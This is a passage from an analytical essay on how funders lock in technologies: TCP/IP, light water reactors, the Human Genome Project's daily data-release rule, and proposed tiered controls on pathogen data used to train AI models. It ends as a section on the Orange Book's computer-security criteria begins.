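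NIST proposed dropping the mandate that September. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, pointed out that the proposal would also widen the standard from "acquisition only" to "acquisition and use". It would strongly encourage agencies to run open protocols as well as buy them. The final version, announced on 15 May 1995 in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2*, removed the requirement to specify GOSIP and allowed Internet standards. But its applicability clause again covered only what agencies should do "when acquiring" equipment. The government withdrew what remained of the standard in 1998.

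### Merit, private demand or public money

A common explanation is that buyers had already chosen TCP/IP. Route Fifty's *Out of step* (1996) accuses regulators of insisting on OSI before "grudgingly accepting" TCP/IP, long after the market had chosen it. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives private firms more credit than most histories do. It argues that start-ups such as Cisco and 3Com succeeded because they met fast-growing demand from large organisations connecting their computers.

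There is good evidence of real private demand for TCP/IP. In the same discussion as Purvy, Dave Crocker (2022) recalls managing engineers at a company that sold software for both protocol families in the late 1980s. Europe was the centre of enthusiasm for OSI, yet European customers, who were not bound by any American grant condition, supplied much of the company's TCP/IP revenue. One customer was ISO's own computing department, whose manager said he had a job to do and had used the best available solution. When the company asked customers whether they wanted tools for moving from TCP/IP to OSI, they overwhelmingly said they wanted tools for moving from OSI to TCP/IP. Crocker recalled this more than thirty years later, but the Corporation for Open Systems had also chosen TCP/IP in 1987, and the trade press reported it at the time.

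By the late 1980s TCP/IP was the better product and was winning even where nobody required it. Its main advantages were that it was finished, cheap and already on many machines, and public money had paid for much of this. Mulvenna and Boland list four causes of its rapid growth: ARPA's funding of academic research, its funding of Berkeley Unix, Sun's decision to include the protocols, and NSFNET. Three of these are federal programmes. Mulvenna had spent years promoting OSI and may have found subsidies a more comfortable explanation than OSI's own faults, but the dates support him. Until at least 1985, almost everyone on the Internet was a researcher or engineer, and the NSF did not open its backbone to commercial traffic until the early 1990s, so the private market grew on top of a large network that the government had already paid for.

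Two European projects also count against a purely technical explanation, since both had good designs but stalled without sustained public support. Cerf and Kahn drew on the datagram design of CYCLADES, a French network, but its director, Louis Pouzin, had publicly attacked the telephone monopolies, and the government cut off its funding between 1975 and 1978. In Britain, Donald Davies proposed a national packet-switched network but got funding for only one node.

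OSI had one advantage over TCP/IP in its datagram protocol, CLNP, which had much longer addresses. In 1992, when the Internet was heading for a shortage of addresses, some of its leaders suggested adopting CLNP or at least considering it. Hundreds of engineers protested, and the leaders lost their positions. Russell attributes this reaction to prejudice against anything from OSI. The Internet's own replacement, IPv6, followed in 1996 and carried only about 1 percent of traffic by 2013. Whatever the merits of CLNP, the engineers kept a protocol they knew had too few addresses, and replacing it was very slow once millions of machines ran it.

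The ARPA decisions of the early 1980s are therefore the most likely cause of TCP/IP's lock-in. They came before the protocol spread, when IBM, Digital Equipment and the telephone companies offered alternatives, and TCP/IP continued to spread after the NSF handed the core of the network to private companies in 1995. The effect of the NSF's condition is harder to judge. Many universities already had TCP/IP in Berkeley Unix, so the condition may have done little more than speed up an adoption that would have happened anyway. No comparable group of universities received the money without the condition, so there is no direct way to tell.

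The success of proprietary networks makes it doubtful that, without ARPA, another open standard would have connected computers from different makers just as well. In 1996, after nearly two decades of work on OSI, Mulvenna and Boland found that users were still largely tied to the products of single vendors, and that this suited the vendors to some extent. Two years earlier, Medin had told Internet engineers that their real enemy had always been proprietary systems. If ARPA had not paid for TCP/IP, IBM would have been the most likely to benefit in the short run.

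## The light water reactor: a submarine requirement in civilian power stations

About five in six of the world's operating power reactors are light water reactors, a kind that the US Navy developed for submarines in the late 1940s and the 1950s. They became this common even though power stations do not need matching reactors. A network protocol becomes more useful as other people adopt it, but a power station feeds the same grid whatever kind of reactor it has.

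### Coolant and moderator

In most reactors, neutrons split atoms of uranium-235, which releases heat and more neutrons. The coolant carries the heat away to make steam. The moderator slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235.

Light water is ordinary water, which both cools the reactor and slows the neutrons. In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the water from boiling, and its heat makes steam in a second circuit. In a boiling water reactor, the steam forms around the fuel and drives the turbine directly. Ordinary water also absorbs some neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more uranium-235 than the 0.7 percent found in nature.

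Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water. A reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, but heavy water is expensive to produce. Gas graphite reactors use graphite blocks as the moderator and a gas as the coolant.

| Design | Coolant | Moderator | Usual fuel | Heat per litre of core (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium | 50–100 kilowatts |
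| Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | 10 kilowatts |
| Gas graphite | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Natural uranium, later enriched | 1–3 kilowatts |

### A small core and its risks

A core has to be big enough for neutrons to slow down before they escape. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020) explains that neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite. If every dimension of the core shrinks to a fifth, its volume shrinks to 1/125. Alvin Weinberg and his colleagues at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, suggested pressurized water for submarines both because it allowed a smaller core and because naval engineers already knew how to work with water.

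A power station has more room than a submarine, but a compact core still saves some steel and concrete. The drawback is that concentrating the heat leaves operators less time to respond if they lose the coolant. After the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 40 an hour later. A light water reactor releases that heat in a core of perhaps 30 cubic metres, about the volume of a small shipping container. Without water, the fuel can start to melt within an hour or so. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted within four hours of the first fault. An early gas graphite reactor of the same power would have a core of around 3,000 cubic metres, mostly graphite that can absorb a lot of heat, so its operators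 would usually have much longer to restore cooling.

Light water also has a safety advantage. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history site, notes that when the water gets too hot, it expands and moderates less, which slows the reaction. In most heavy water reactors, losing coolant briefly speeds up the reaction because the moderator sits in a separate tank and stays in place. These reactors therefore need very fast shutdown systems, though the tank can also absorb heat in an emergency. The Chernobyl reactor was cooled by water but moderated by graphite, which can burn, and its reaction accelerated as the water boiled away. Light water's power density is a safety disadvantage, but it does not alone determine which design is safest.

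### From Oak Ridge to Shippingport

In 1946 the Navy sent a small group to Oak Ridge to learn about nuclear technology, led by Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineer who later became an admiral. The group worked on a proposed gas-cooled reactor for civilian power. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan 1990), an official history, recounts that Rickover was startled by how little the scientists knew about the safety and reliability that engineers had to achieve. The reactor was never built, and some of its engineers moved to the submarine project.

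Rickover needed a plant that would work safely and reliably in a combat ship. His office dropped gas cooling for naval use in 1949 and pursued two designs, pressurized water with Westinghouse and liquid sodium with General Electric. At first he preferred sodium, which promised high efficiency and silent pumps. But the water-cooled reactor was simpler and closer to completion, and he built a full-size prototype of it in Idaho without trying a cheaper pilot model first. On 31 May 1953 steam from the prototype turned a propeller shaft, and in June the plant completed a simulated Atlantic crossing. The submarine *Nautilus* went to sea with the same type of reactor in January 1955.

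The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* followed in 1957, but its steam equipment leaked and repairs were difficult. Two years later the Navy replaced its reactor with a pressurized water one. The Navy had already ruled out gas cooling, partly because it needed a compact plant, and its experience with *Seawolf* led it to rule out sodium as well.

By this time the Navy had paid for much of what a civilian manufacturer would need. Rickover had chosen zirconium for the fuel's structure and cladding because it resists corrosion and absorbs few neutrons. Bovey, in *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*, reports that American producers made about 86 pounds of it in 1948, at $135 to $235 a pound. In 1955 the government contracted for 2.2 million pounds a year at $4.80 to $8. Rickover's office also sponsored the standard engineering handbooks and helped set up a school that trained hundreds of engineers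 for the nuclear industry.

Rickover may not have thought light water was best for power stations. During a discussion of civilian reactors at a congressional hearing in 1957, Representative Chet Holifield asked him which reactor he would choose. Rickover answered, "Gas cooled." Several committee members were keen on gas and had been pressing him, so the answer may not have been a considered judgement. But it suggests that the Navy chose light water with ships in mind.

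The first large American nuclear power station came out of the naval programme. When President Eisenhower cancelled a troubled project to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, turned it into a project for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and put Rickover in charge. The government wanted quick results because Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors of their own. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, Rickover and the AEC chose pressurized water because the submarine prototype had worked so well.

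Shippingport started up in December 1957. It cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant, so it did not show that nuclear power was economical, but it gave industry a working model. Manufacturers widely adopted its fuel, uranium dioxide in tubes of zirconium alloy, and many of its pumps, valves and steam generators were the first designed for civilian nuclear use. Ten New England utilities then paid for a pressurized water plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, which reached full power in January 1961 and cost 23 percent less than projected.

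### Fixed prices and foreign buyers

From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered utilities complete plants at a fixed price and paid for any cost overruns themselves. Both firms lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold this way, but the low prices convinced other utilities that nuclear power was cheap, and many ordered plants without the same protection. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Energy Department, found that utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of light water capacity before the first full-scale commercial plants came online.

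General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors below cost to win early buyers, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the owner of a better technology to do. But the government had already paid both companies to learn the technology, and no American company had comparable experience with heavy water or gas graphite reactors. The link to submarines is weaker for General Electric's product, the boiling water reactor, which grew out of AEC experiments and which the Navy did not use. It still shared fuel technology and materials with the naval reactors.

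Abroad, light water reactors arrived later and often displaced other designs. Britain and France started with gas graphite reactors, partly because these could run on natural uranium. From 1958 the US government offered European utilities loans and a guaranteed supply of enriched uranium if they bought American designs. West Germany and Sweden worked on heavy water before turning to light water. Japan bought its first commercial reactor, a gas graphite design, from Britain, and then also switched to light water. France gave up its own design in 1969, after years of argument between the state utility, which wanted light water, and the atomic energy agency. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors for longer and opened its only pressurized water station in 1995. Canada and India stayed with heavy water.

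### Cowan's argument

In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan used this history to illustrate the theory of competition under increasing returns. He argued that light water dominated largely because the Navy had adopted it early and developed it intensively. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a large head start, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Engineers considered it inferior to at least some of the alternatives.

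Cowan's explanation rests partly on increasing returns from experience, as in Arthur's model. He added a second mechanism, learning about payoffs. Nobody knows at the outset how good each design will be, and the main way to find out is to build it, so the merits of an unused design remain unknown.

Suppose utilities have built enough light water plants to know that each is worth 10 points. A gas-cooled plant is equally likely to be worth 6 or 13, an average of 9.5. A utility that cares only about its own plant chooses light water, and so does the next one. After 20 plants, they know no more about gas cooling than when they started. A funder that cared about all 20 would build one gas-cooled plant first. It would expect to lose half a point on that plant, but there is a 50 percent chance that the other 19 would each gain 3 points, an expected gain of 28.5 points.

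Utilities that overrate light water will discover the mistake when they build it, but if they underrate gas cooling, they will build no gas-cooled reactors and may never find out. Unlike the lock-in in Arthur's model, this kind can happen even if experience never makes a reactor cheaper or better.

### Was light water really worse?

Cowan's evidence included load factors, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce if it ran at full power all the time. The averages were about 63 percent for light water reactors and 73 percent for heavy water reactors. Part of the gap arises because operators have to shut down light water reactors to refuel them but can refuel most heavy water reactors while they run. The gap may also reflect who ran the plants. One utility, Ontario Hydro, owned a large share of the heavy water reactors, whereas many companies ran the light water plants,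 often with only one or two each.

Light water reactors have also improved a great deal since then. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports in *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) that the average for all reactor types was 83.7 percent in 2025. Most of those reactors are light water, so their old figure evidently wasn't a fixed limit. The improvement doesn't refute Cowan, who thought the alternatives had missed just such decades of heavy use.

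He also cited a comparison in which Pickering, a heavy water station near Toronto, produced cheaper electricity than Zion, a light water station near Chicago. Both dated from the early 1970s and had a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. But the comparison covered only one pair of plants, in two countries, and Pickering's owner, Ontario Hydro, was a public utility that could borrow with a provincial guarantee, while Zion's owner was private. Neither plant aged well, and both had stopped operating by the end of 1997, when Ontario Hydro laid up Pickering's four original reactors. Two of these later restarted, but Zion never did.

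Cowan accepted that nobody can prove light water reactors inferior. A fair test would compare them with heavy water and gas graphite reactors that had received as much money and use, and no such reactors exist.

Gillespie and colleagues found that the cost of building American plants rose throughout the period, which raises a different problem for his account. The first mechanism would have had a clear basis if experience had made light water cheaper to build. Plants became larger and more complex, safety rules tightened, and about half of the utilities bought only one reactor, so they had little chance to apply what they learned. Manufacturers and operators may still have improved in other ways, as the later load factors suggest.

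The second mechanism also fits the order boom poorly, because utilities could hardly have learned the payoffs from full-scale plants that had not yet run. In the 1960s they were acting more on confidence than on knowledge. They had the manufacturers' prices, a few small demonstration plants and the Navy's record at sea, which may have been enough to make light water look like the safe choice.

### How much credit the Navy deserves

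Gillespie and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the outcome in the United States. On their account, light water reactors were the most economical and reliable in the AEC's experiments and demonstrations, and the agency concentrated on them after other designs failed in a second round of demonstration plants.

Light water had an advantage in that contest because it entered with years of naval development behind it. The naval and civilian programs also shared people. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts that Shippingport's success raised the profile of Milton Shaw, who became head of the AEC's reactor development in 1964. Still, the failures of other designs were real, and the Navy's own trouble with sodium suggests that at least one alternative was hard to make reliable even with generous funding.

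Fuel supply may have mattered as much as the submarines. The United States had built enormous enrichment plants for nuclear weapons, so it could supply the enriched uranium that light water reactors need. Countries without such plants had good reason to prefer heavy water or graphite, but that reason became much weaker once American enriched uranium was available on attractive terms. Without nuclear submarines, the United States would still have had the enrichment plants and might well have chosen light water for its power stations. The Soviet Union also had enrichment plants and developed its own pressurized water reactors, but it had a nuclear submarine programme too, so its choice fits either explanation.

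The Navy's requirement meets the three conditions for crediting a funder. It preceded the civilian market. There was a workable alternative, since Britain opened a gas graphite station in 1956, the year before Shippingport. Light water also spread through utilities the Navy did not control. The requirement probably determined what American manufacturers were ready to sell in 1963, and the fixed-price offers then brought in orders. It is much less certain that the requirement determined which design eventually won, because cheap enriched fuel also favoured light water.

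### Reactor choice in 2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* lists 417 reactors in operation, of which 307 are pressurized water reactors and 43 are boiling water reactors. These two light water types make up 84 percent of the units and 90 percent of the capacity. Another 46 are heavy water reactors, and 8 are older gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors, all in Britain.

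Light water's share is even higher among new plants. In December 2025 the IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* listed 62 reactors, 57 of them light water. The other five were a heavy water reactor and four fast reactors, which have no moderator and use liquid metal as coolant. Another 122 reactors are planned, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. It groups them by country, not type, but more than half are in China and Russia, which mostly build pressurized water reactors.

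Public funding has loosened the lock-in only slightly so far. All five exceptions on the IAEA's list were state projects, in China, India and Russia. China has gone furthest with gas cooling. It built a 150-megawatt demonstration plant and started on a 600-megawatt version at Xuwei in November 2026 (World Nuclear Association, *Reactor Database*). China Daily (2026) describes this as the technology's first commercial use. The state paid for a trial that ordinary utilities had little reason to fund, which is the remedy Cowan's second mechanism implies.

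Xuwei is a limited challenge to light water because it is meant to supply steam to the petrochemical industry as well as electricity, and a gas-cooled reactor can reach higher temperatures than a light water one. World Nuclear News' *China starts construction of innovative nuclear project* reports that the site will combine the gas-cooled reactor with two pressurized water reactors. So a customer that needs unusually hot steam is adopting gas cooling, while utilities that want only electricity keep ordering light water reactors.

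The US Energy Department has agreed to share the cost of a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and a gas-cooled one in Texas, but in autumn 2026 the World Nuclear Association still listed no American power reactor as under construction. All of Canada's operating power reactors use heavy water, but in June 2026 Ontario's publicly owned utility began building a boiling water reactor, a light water design, at Darlington.

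## The Human Genome Project: daily release of DNA data

The Navy's requirement determined how engineers built a machine, but funders can also make rules about what researchers do with their results. Between 1990 and 2003, laboratories in six countries worked out the order of the roughly three billion letters in human DNA for the Human Genome Project. From 1996, under an agreement called the Bermuda Principles, the project expected them to put new sequence online every day, often years before it would have appeared in a journal. Two biologists brought this practice from their work on a worm, and the funders then made it hard for laboratories to refuse.

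### From six months to one day

Biologists in the 1980s usually shared data when a journal published their results, though those hunting for disease genes sometimes kept it from rivals even after publication. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and the Energy Department wanted the genome project to move faster. In 1992 they gave the laboratories they funded six months to deposit new maps and sequences in public databases. The NIH's genome institute dates this policy to 1991 (NHGRI, 2003). The six months gave researchers time to check their data, get a head start on analysing it and apply for patents.

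Biologists who studied the nematode worm *C. elegans* were already sharing results before publication when the Human Genome Project began. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the habit to Sydney Brenner's laboratory in Cambridge, England, where research on the worm took off in the 1960s. Researchers who trained there divided the study of the worm's anatomy among themselves. Their projects took years, so they swapped unpublished results at meetings and through a newsletter, which helped them avoid repeating each other's work. In the 1980s John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St. Louis worked together on a map of the worm's genome, and Sulston sent updates to other laboratories on magnetic tape. James Watson, who ran the NIH's part of the human project, saw the nearly complete map taped to a wall at a conference in 1989 and decided that the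 human project should copy the worm biologists' methods.

Daily release also depended on better software. A sequencing machine could read only a few hundred letters at a time, so a laboratory read many overlapping fragments and a program joined them into longer stretches. Staff then closed the gaps and corrected the errors, which was the slowest part. Until 1993 Sulston and Waterston released only finished sequence, because the unfinished stretches contained too many mistakes. As the programs improved, their laboratories began posting unfinished sequence as well, from about the end of 1994. They aimed to post it daily, but in January 1996 Sulston's laboratory, the Sanger Centre, was still posting it only once a week.

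### The case for speed

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome, 99 percent of which was still to be done. Sulston wrote on a whiteboard that laboratories should automatically release every stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters, "preferably daily", and submit finished sequence to the public databases at once.

Suppose a laboratory in Houston assembles a stretch of 5,000 letters on 1 March. Under the six-month rule, other laboratories might not see it until 1 September, and one of them could spend the summer sequencing the same stretch. Under the new rule, they see it on 2 March and can work on something else. Any laboratory that already has overlapping sequence can compare the two and tell Houston about discrepancies.

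Regular release also showed which laboratories were keeping their promises. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Energy Department's sequencing institute, called this effect "punishment by public humiliation". Each laboratory registered the regions it planned to sequence so that others would stay away, so a slow laboratory could block a region by claiming it. In 1997 the project therefore limited each laboratory's claims to about three times the amount of sequence it had released in the previous year.

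None of this strictly required daily release. The mouse project had just cut its delay from 90 days to 30, and a plant genome project allowed three months. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist who boycotted the meeting, thought researchers needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of a non-profit sequencing institute in Maryland, did not mind laboratories choosing nightly release but objected to imposing it on everyone. Sulston replied that people who distrusted the unfinished data could ignore it.

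Many laboratories did not meet the daily standard, and in 1997 some were releasing data only once a quarter. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly an aspiration, and that releasing data before publication at all was the more important change.

### Release as a defence against patents

Supporters of the Principles also wanted to stop people from patenting raw sequence. In 1991 Venter and Adams, then at the NIH, sequenced fragments of hundreds of genes active in the human brain. The NIH applied for patents on the fragments and the genes they came from, although nobody knew what many of those genes did. Watson fought the applications and left his post during the dispute. The NIH dropped the applications in 1994, but by then several companies were seeking similar patents.

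An invention must be new to be patented. If Houston's 5,000 letters are online from 2 March, a company that first reads them in April can no longer claim the bare sequence. It can still patent something it later discovers about the gene, such as a test for a disease, and many supporters of the Principles hoped that companies would. Parts of the drug industry agreed with them. Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to sequence gene fragments and release them within 48 hours, because it feared that drug developers would otherwise need permission from many patent holders at once.

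Daily release could also prevent a laboratory from patenting its own discoveries, depending on where it was. American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply, whereas in Europe publication usually ended the chance of a patent immediately. A German laboratory that released its data daily therefore gave up patent rights that an American one could keep.

### How two funders made it binding

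The participants in Bermuda endorsed the Principles by a show of hands, but most had no authority to commit their funders. Funders made the Principles binding through grant conditions. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for the Sanger Centre's human sequencing and had organised the meeting, adopted them in 1996. That April the NIH told its grantees to release data "as rapidly as possible", and a year later it required release within 24 hours for stretches of at least 2,000 letters. It could not simply forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities and other grant recipients the first right to patent their inventions. Instead it discouraged patents on bare sequence and said it would watch for applications, and its grantees seem to have filed none.

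These two funders paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing and could have finished the genome alone, which gave them leverage over the other countries. In Germany's genome programme, researchers could keep their data confidential for up to six months, and the research ministry had promised a group of eight chemical and pharmaceutical companies privileged access for the next three. In March 1997 Francis Collins, Watson's successor at the NIH, and his counterpart at the Energy Department wrote that if these restrictions continued, Germany was by definition not taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to turn down a grant of about $12 million. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories, but the companies kept their privileged access to data from the rest of the programme until 2004. The ministry later found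 no patents that it could trace to this access.

Japan's science agency checked finished sequence before making it public, so release could come six months after a laboratory did the work. After the American and British funders complained, the agency informally let its scientists follow the Principles, but it never adopted them in writing. France's national sequencing centre released its own human sequence daily but could not promise the same for joint projects with other French laboratories. China had to accept the Principles to join the project in 1999.

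Anyone who refused to release data daily would be left out, as with ARPA's switch to TCP/IP in 1983. Compliance was also easier to check than under the OSI purchasing rule, because anyone could look at a laboratory's website.

### Celera's genes

In May 1998 Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years. It planned to sell access to its database, patent selected genes and release data every three months. Some critics called for an end to federal funding of the public project. At a congressional hearing that June, Collins argued that quarterly release was weaker than the 24-hour standard and that nothing obliged Celera to keep its promise. Daily release, which had divided geneticists two years earlier, became an argument for the public project's survival. The project kept its funding, and Celera never made the quarterly releases. Both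 sides published drafts of the genome in February 2001.

Celera's draft also made it possible to measure what restrictions on data cost. Academics could use the draft free of charge for non-commercial research. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any product based on it, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. These terms applied to a gene only until the public project had sequenced it too, which it had done for all of Celera's genes by 2003. The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with those that entered the public domain that year:

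| | Celera genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Average papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The table exaggerates the effect of Celera's terms, because the public project had prioritized some genes that already looked medically important. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap in diagnostic tests shrank to 1.4 percentage points, still almost a quarter of the 6 percent average for all human genes.

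Williams then followed the same genes over time and found that the number of new papers on a gene rose in the first year after it left Celera's control and stayed higher. She also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which came first. For years afterwards, the genes sequenced in 2003 remained less likely than those sequenced in 2002 to have a known link to a disease or other trait. From all her results, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent.

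Williams suggests several reasons why such short-lived terms did so much damage. A company usually negotiated its licence only after developing a product. If the company had spent $2 million on a diagnostic test, Celera could then demand most of the profit, and a company that foresaw this might never start. Academics were often unsure what the terms allowed. One told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

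The study supports putting sequence in the public domain, but it does not show that daily release was better than a six-month delay. Its last comparison is consistent with a gene losing a year of research for each extra year under Celera's terms. If a delay in release has a similar effect, six months would also have set research back, but Williams did not test that. Some researchers may also have switched to other genes rather than done less research. The study also does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera, whose competition probably meant the whole sequence was available sooner. The public project moved its completion target from 2005 to 2003.

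Celera restricted its data through contracts, and patents may affect research differently. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and found that patents had little effect on later research. The Principles may therefore have done more good by keeping sequence out of restrictive contracts than by blocking patents, although patents had been the greater worry in 1996.

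### What became of the rule

In 2000 the NIH's genome institute (NHGRI) began requiring weekly release of raw data from newer sequencing methods. In return, it let the producers reserve the right to publish the first large-scale analysis, which led to a dispute over what other scientists could do with the data in the meantime. The Wellcome Trust brought the two sides together in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003. They agreed to keep releasing sequence before publication and to extend the practice to other "community resource projects", which exist mainly to produce data for others to use. The policy that NHGRI proposed that February kept the 24-hour limit for assembled stretches of DNA and dropped the restrictions on use. It encouraged rapid release of other kinds of resources but set no deadline for them.

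The project's reference genome came from a few anonymous donors, but later studies linked the DNA of thousands of people to their medical records, so their data needed different treatment. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes how the NIH expanded data sharing while controlling access. From 2007, the NIH expected grant holders to share data from studies that searched whole genomes for links to disease, whatever the size of the grant. It put the data in a controlled archive, where a committee of federal employees decides who may use it. The NIH's All of Us programme restricts use further. Researchers analyse the data inside the programme's own computing system and cannot take out individual records or any AI model they train there.

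The NIH's 2014 policy for genomic data generally allows up to six months between submission and release, the same delay as in 1992. In April 2025 the agency barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from its controlled archives. *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell, 2021) reports that repositories around the world hold genetic data from tens of millions of people, but scientists are struggling to keep the data freely available.

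The Bermuda Principles only partly meet the test for crediting a funder. They were adopted before daily release had spread beyond a few laboratories, and longer delays, from 30 days to six months, were workable. But Sulston and Waterston would have released their data daily without any grant condition. The funders' contribution was to bring in laboratories that would otherwise have waited, such as those in Germany. Early release of large shared data sets has outlasted the project, but it still relies heavily on funders' rules, so it has not clearly outlasted their control. The 24-hour deadline survived only in a narrow field.

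### Open archives become training data

The public archives are more firmly locked in than the 24-hour release rule. GenBank, the American sequence database, exchanges new data every day with its European and Japanese counterparts. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar gene can compare it with every sequence already there, so each deposit makes the archives more useful, and this would be true without the 24-hour rule. Many journals have required authors to deposit their sequences since before the Bermuda meeting.

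AI developers now depend on the archives too. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. The 2020 version was trained on about 170,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive founded in 1971. It also used public sequence databases. Two positions in a protein that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein, and a program can detect such pairs only by comparing many related sequences. Genomic language models, such as Evo 2, are trained to predict the next letter of DNA, much as chatbots are trained to predict the next word. They need trillions of letters, most of them from public archives.

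The Bermuda Principles contributed only a little to this. The Protein Data Bank kept some of its structures private for up to four years after publication, yet it became one of the most valuable training sets in biology. AI developers needed open, plentiful data in a common format, and release within a day mattered much less. The scientists who set up the archives could hardly have foreseen this use, which fits David's observation that founders rarely consider what others will build around their choices.

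### A proposal to restrict new pathogen data

Open archives also let anyone train a model on data about dangerous viruses, so some developers have left certain viral data out of their training sets. Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 both performed worse on virus-related tasks as a result. But each developer has to guess what to exclude, and others can still train on the data because they remain online.

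*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes controlling access to the data instead. Its Biosecurity Data Levels sort biological data into five tiers by how much the data might help an AI system make pathogens more dangerous. The lowest tier, which contains the vast majority of biological data, would stay open. Controls on the higher tiers would rise from logged access to identity checks, then to approval of each use and advance screening. In the top two tiers, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing system instead of downloading the data, much as they do in All of Us. The rules would cover only new data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

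*Science* published a version of the proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, which calls on governments and research funders to act. More than 100 researchers had endorsed a more general call for controls on data, which came before the tiers. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* incorrectly reports that they endorsed the framework itself.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board that would write the rules for all laboratories, including private ones. Researchers would have a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. If Congress does not act, the NIH could introduce a first version. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this a stopgap, because grant conditions do not bind companies that take no public money and an agency that funds research may not judge its risks impartially.

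The National Academies had already objected in 2025 that it is hard to know in advance which data will give a model a dangerous ability, and that data that could help it predict whether a virus will become more harmful could also help it design a safer vaccine. A restriction broad enough to work might therefore block much useful research. Bloomfield and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping the upper tiers narrow, but they acknowledge that the tiers assume a model needs data closely related to an ability to acquire it. If future models can learn the same things from unrestricted data, the tiers will need revision. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, also considers it an open question how broad such controls should be.

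An exception for serious outbreaks would be hard to apply, because it would have to take effect before anyone could be sure that an outbreak was serious. When scientists in China posted the genome of a new coronavirus in January 2020, officials had confirmed only about 40 cases, and vaccine designers started work within days.

Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that the worst outcomes are worth trying to prevent even though nobody knows when they might happen. Officials can release restricted data later but cannot recall data that are already online, which strengthens her case. David advises governments to keep their options open in situations like this. But waiting can hold back research. Celera's terms still seem to have discouraged a good deal of work, even though they exempted academic research and lasted two years at most. Security checks differ from commercial licences,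 but they too could put off researchers who are unsure what the rules allow.

Restrictions are also harder to enforce than openness. The genome project could tolerate a few laboratories releasing data late, but a single laboratory that posts restricted data can defeat the restriction everywhere. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, most data in the higher tiers come from the United States, so American rules would cover much of the problem at first. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

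## The Orange Book: a failed attempt to create a market for high-assurance computers

It is much harder to check whether a computer can keep information secret than whether a laboratory has released its data, because a security flaw may stay hidden until someone exploits it. In 1983 the US Defense Department published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which most people called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It set out criteria for rating the security of commercial computers, and the top rating required mathematical proof. The department wanted assurance as well as security features, and hoped manufacturers would supply both because customers would pay for them.

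### Secrets on a shared computer

Early computers usually ran one job at a time, and the armed forces could protect classified work by locking the room. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran mostly unclassified flights and a few secret ones, and wanted people without security clearance to use the mainframe that held the secret information. A government panel reported in 1970 that existing technology could not make this safe. In 1972, a second panel estimated that the lack of secure shared machines cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

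Ordinary file permissions could not solve the problem. Specialists call them discretionary access control, because each file's owner decides who may use it. Suppose an analyst keeps a Top Secret list of targets in a file that only she can open, and then uses a text editor that an enemy has tampered with. The editor runs with her permissions, so it can copy the list into a file that everyone can read.

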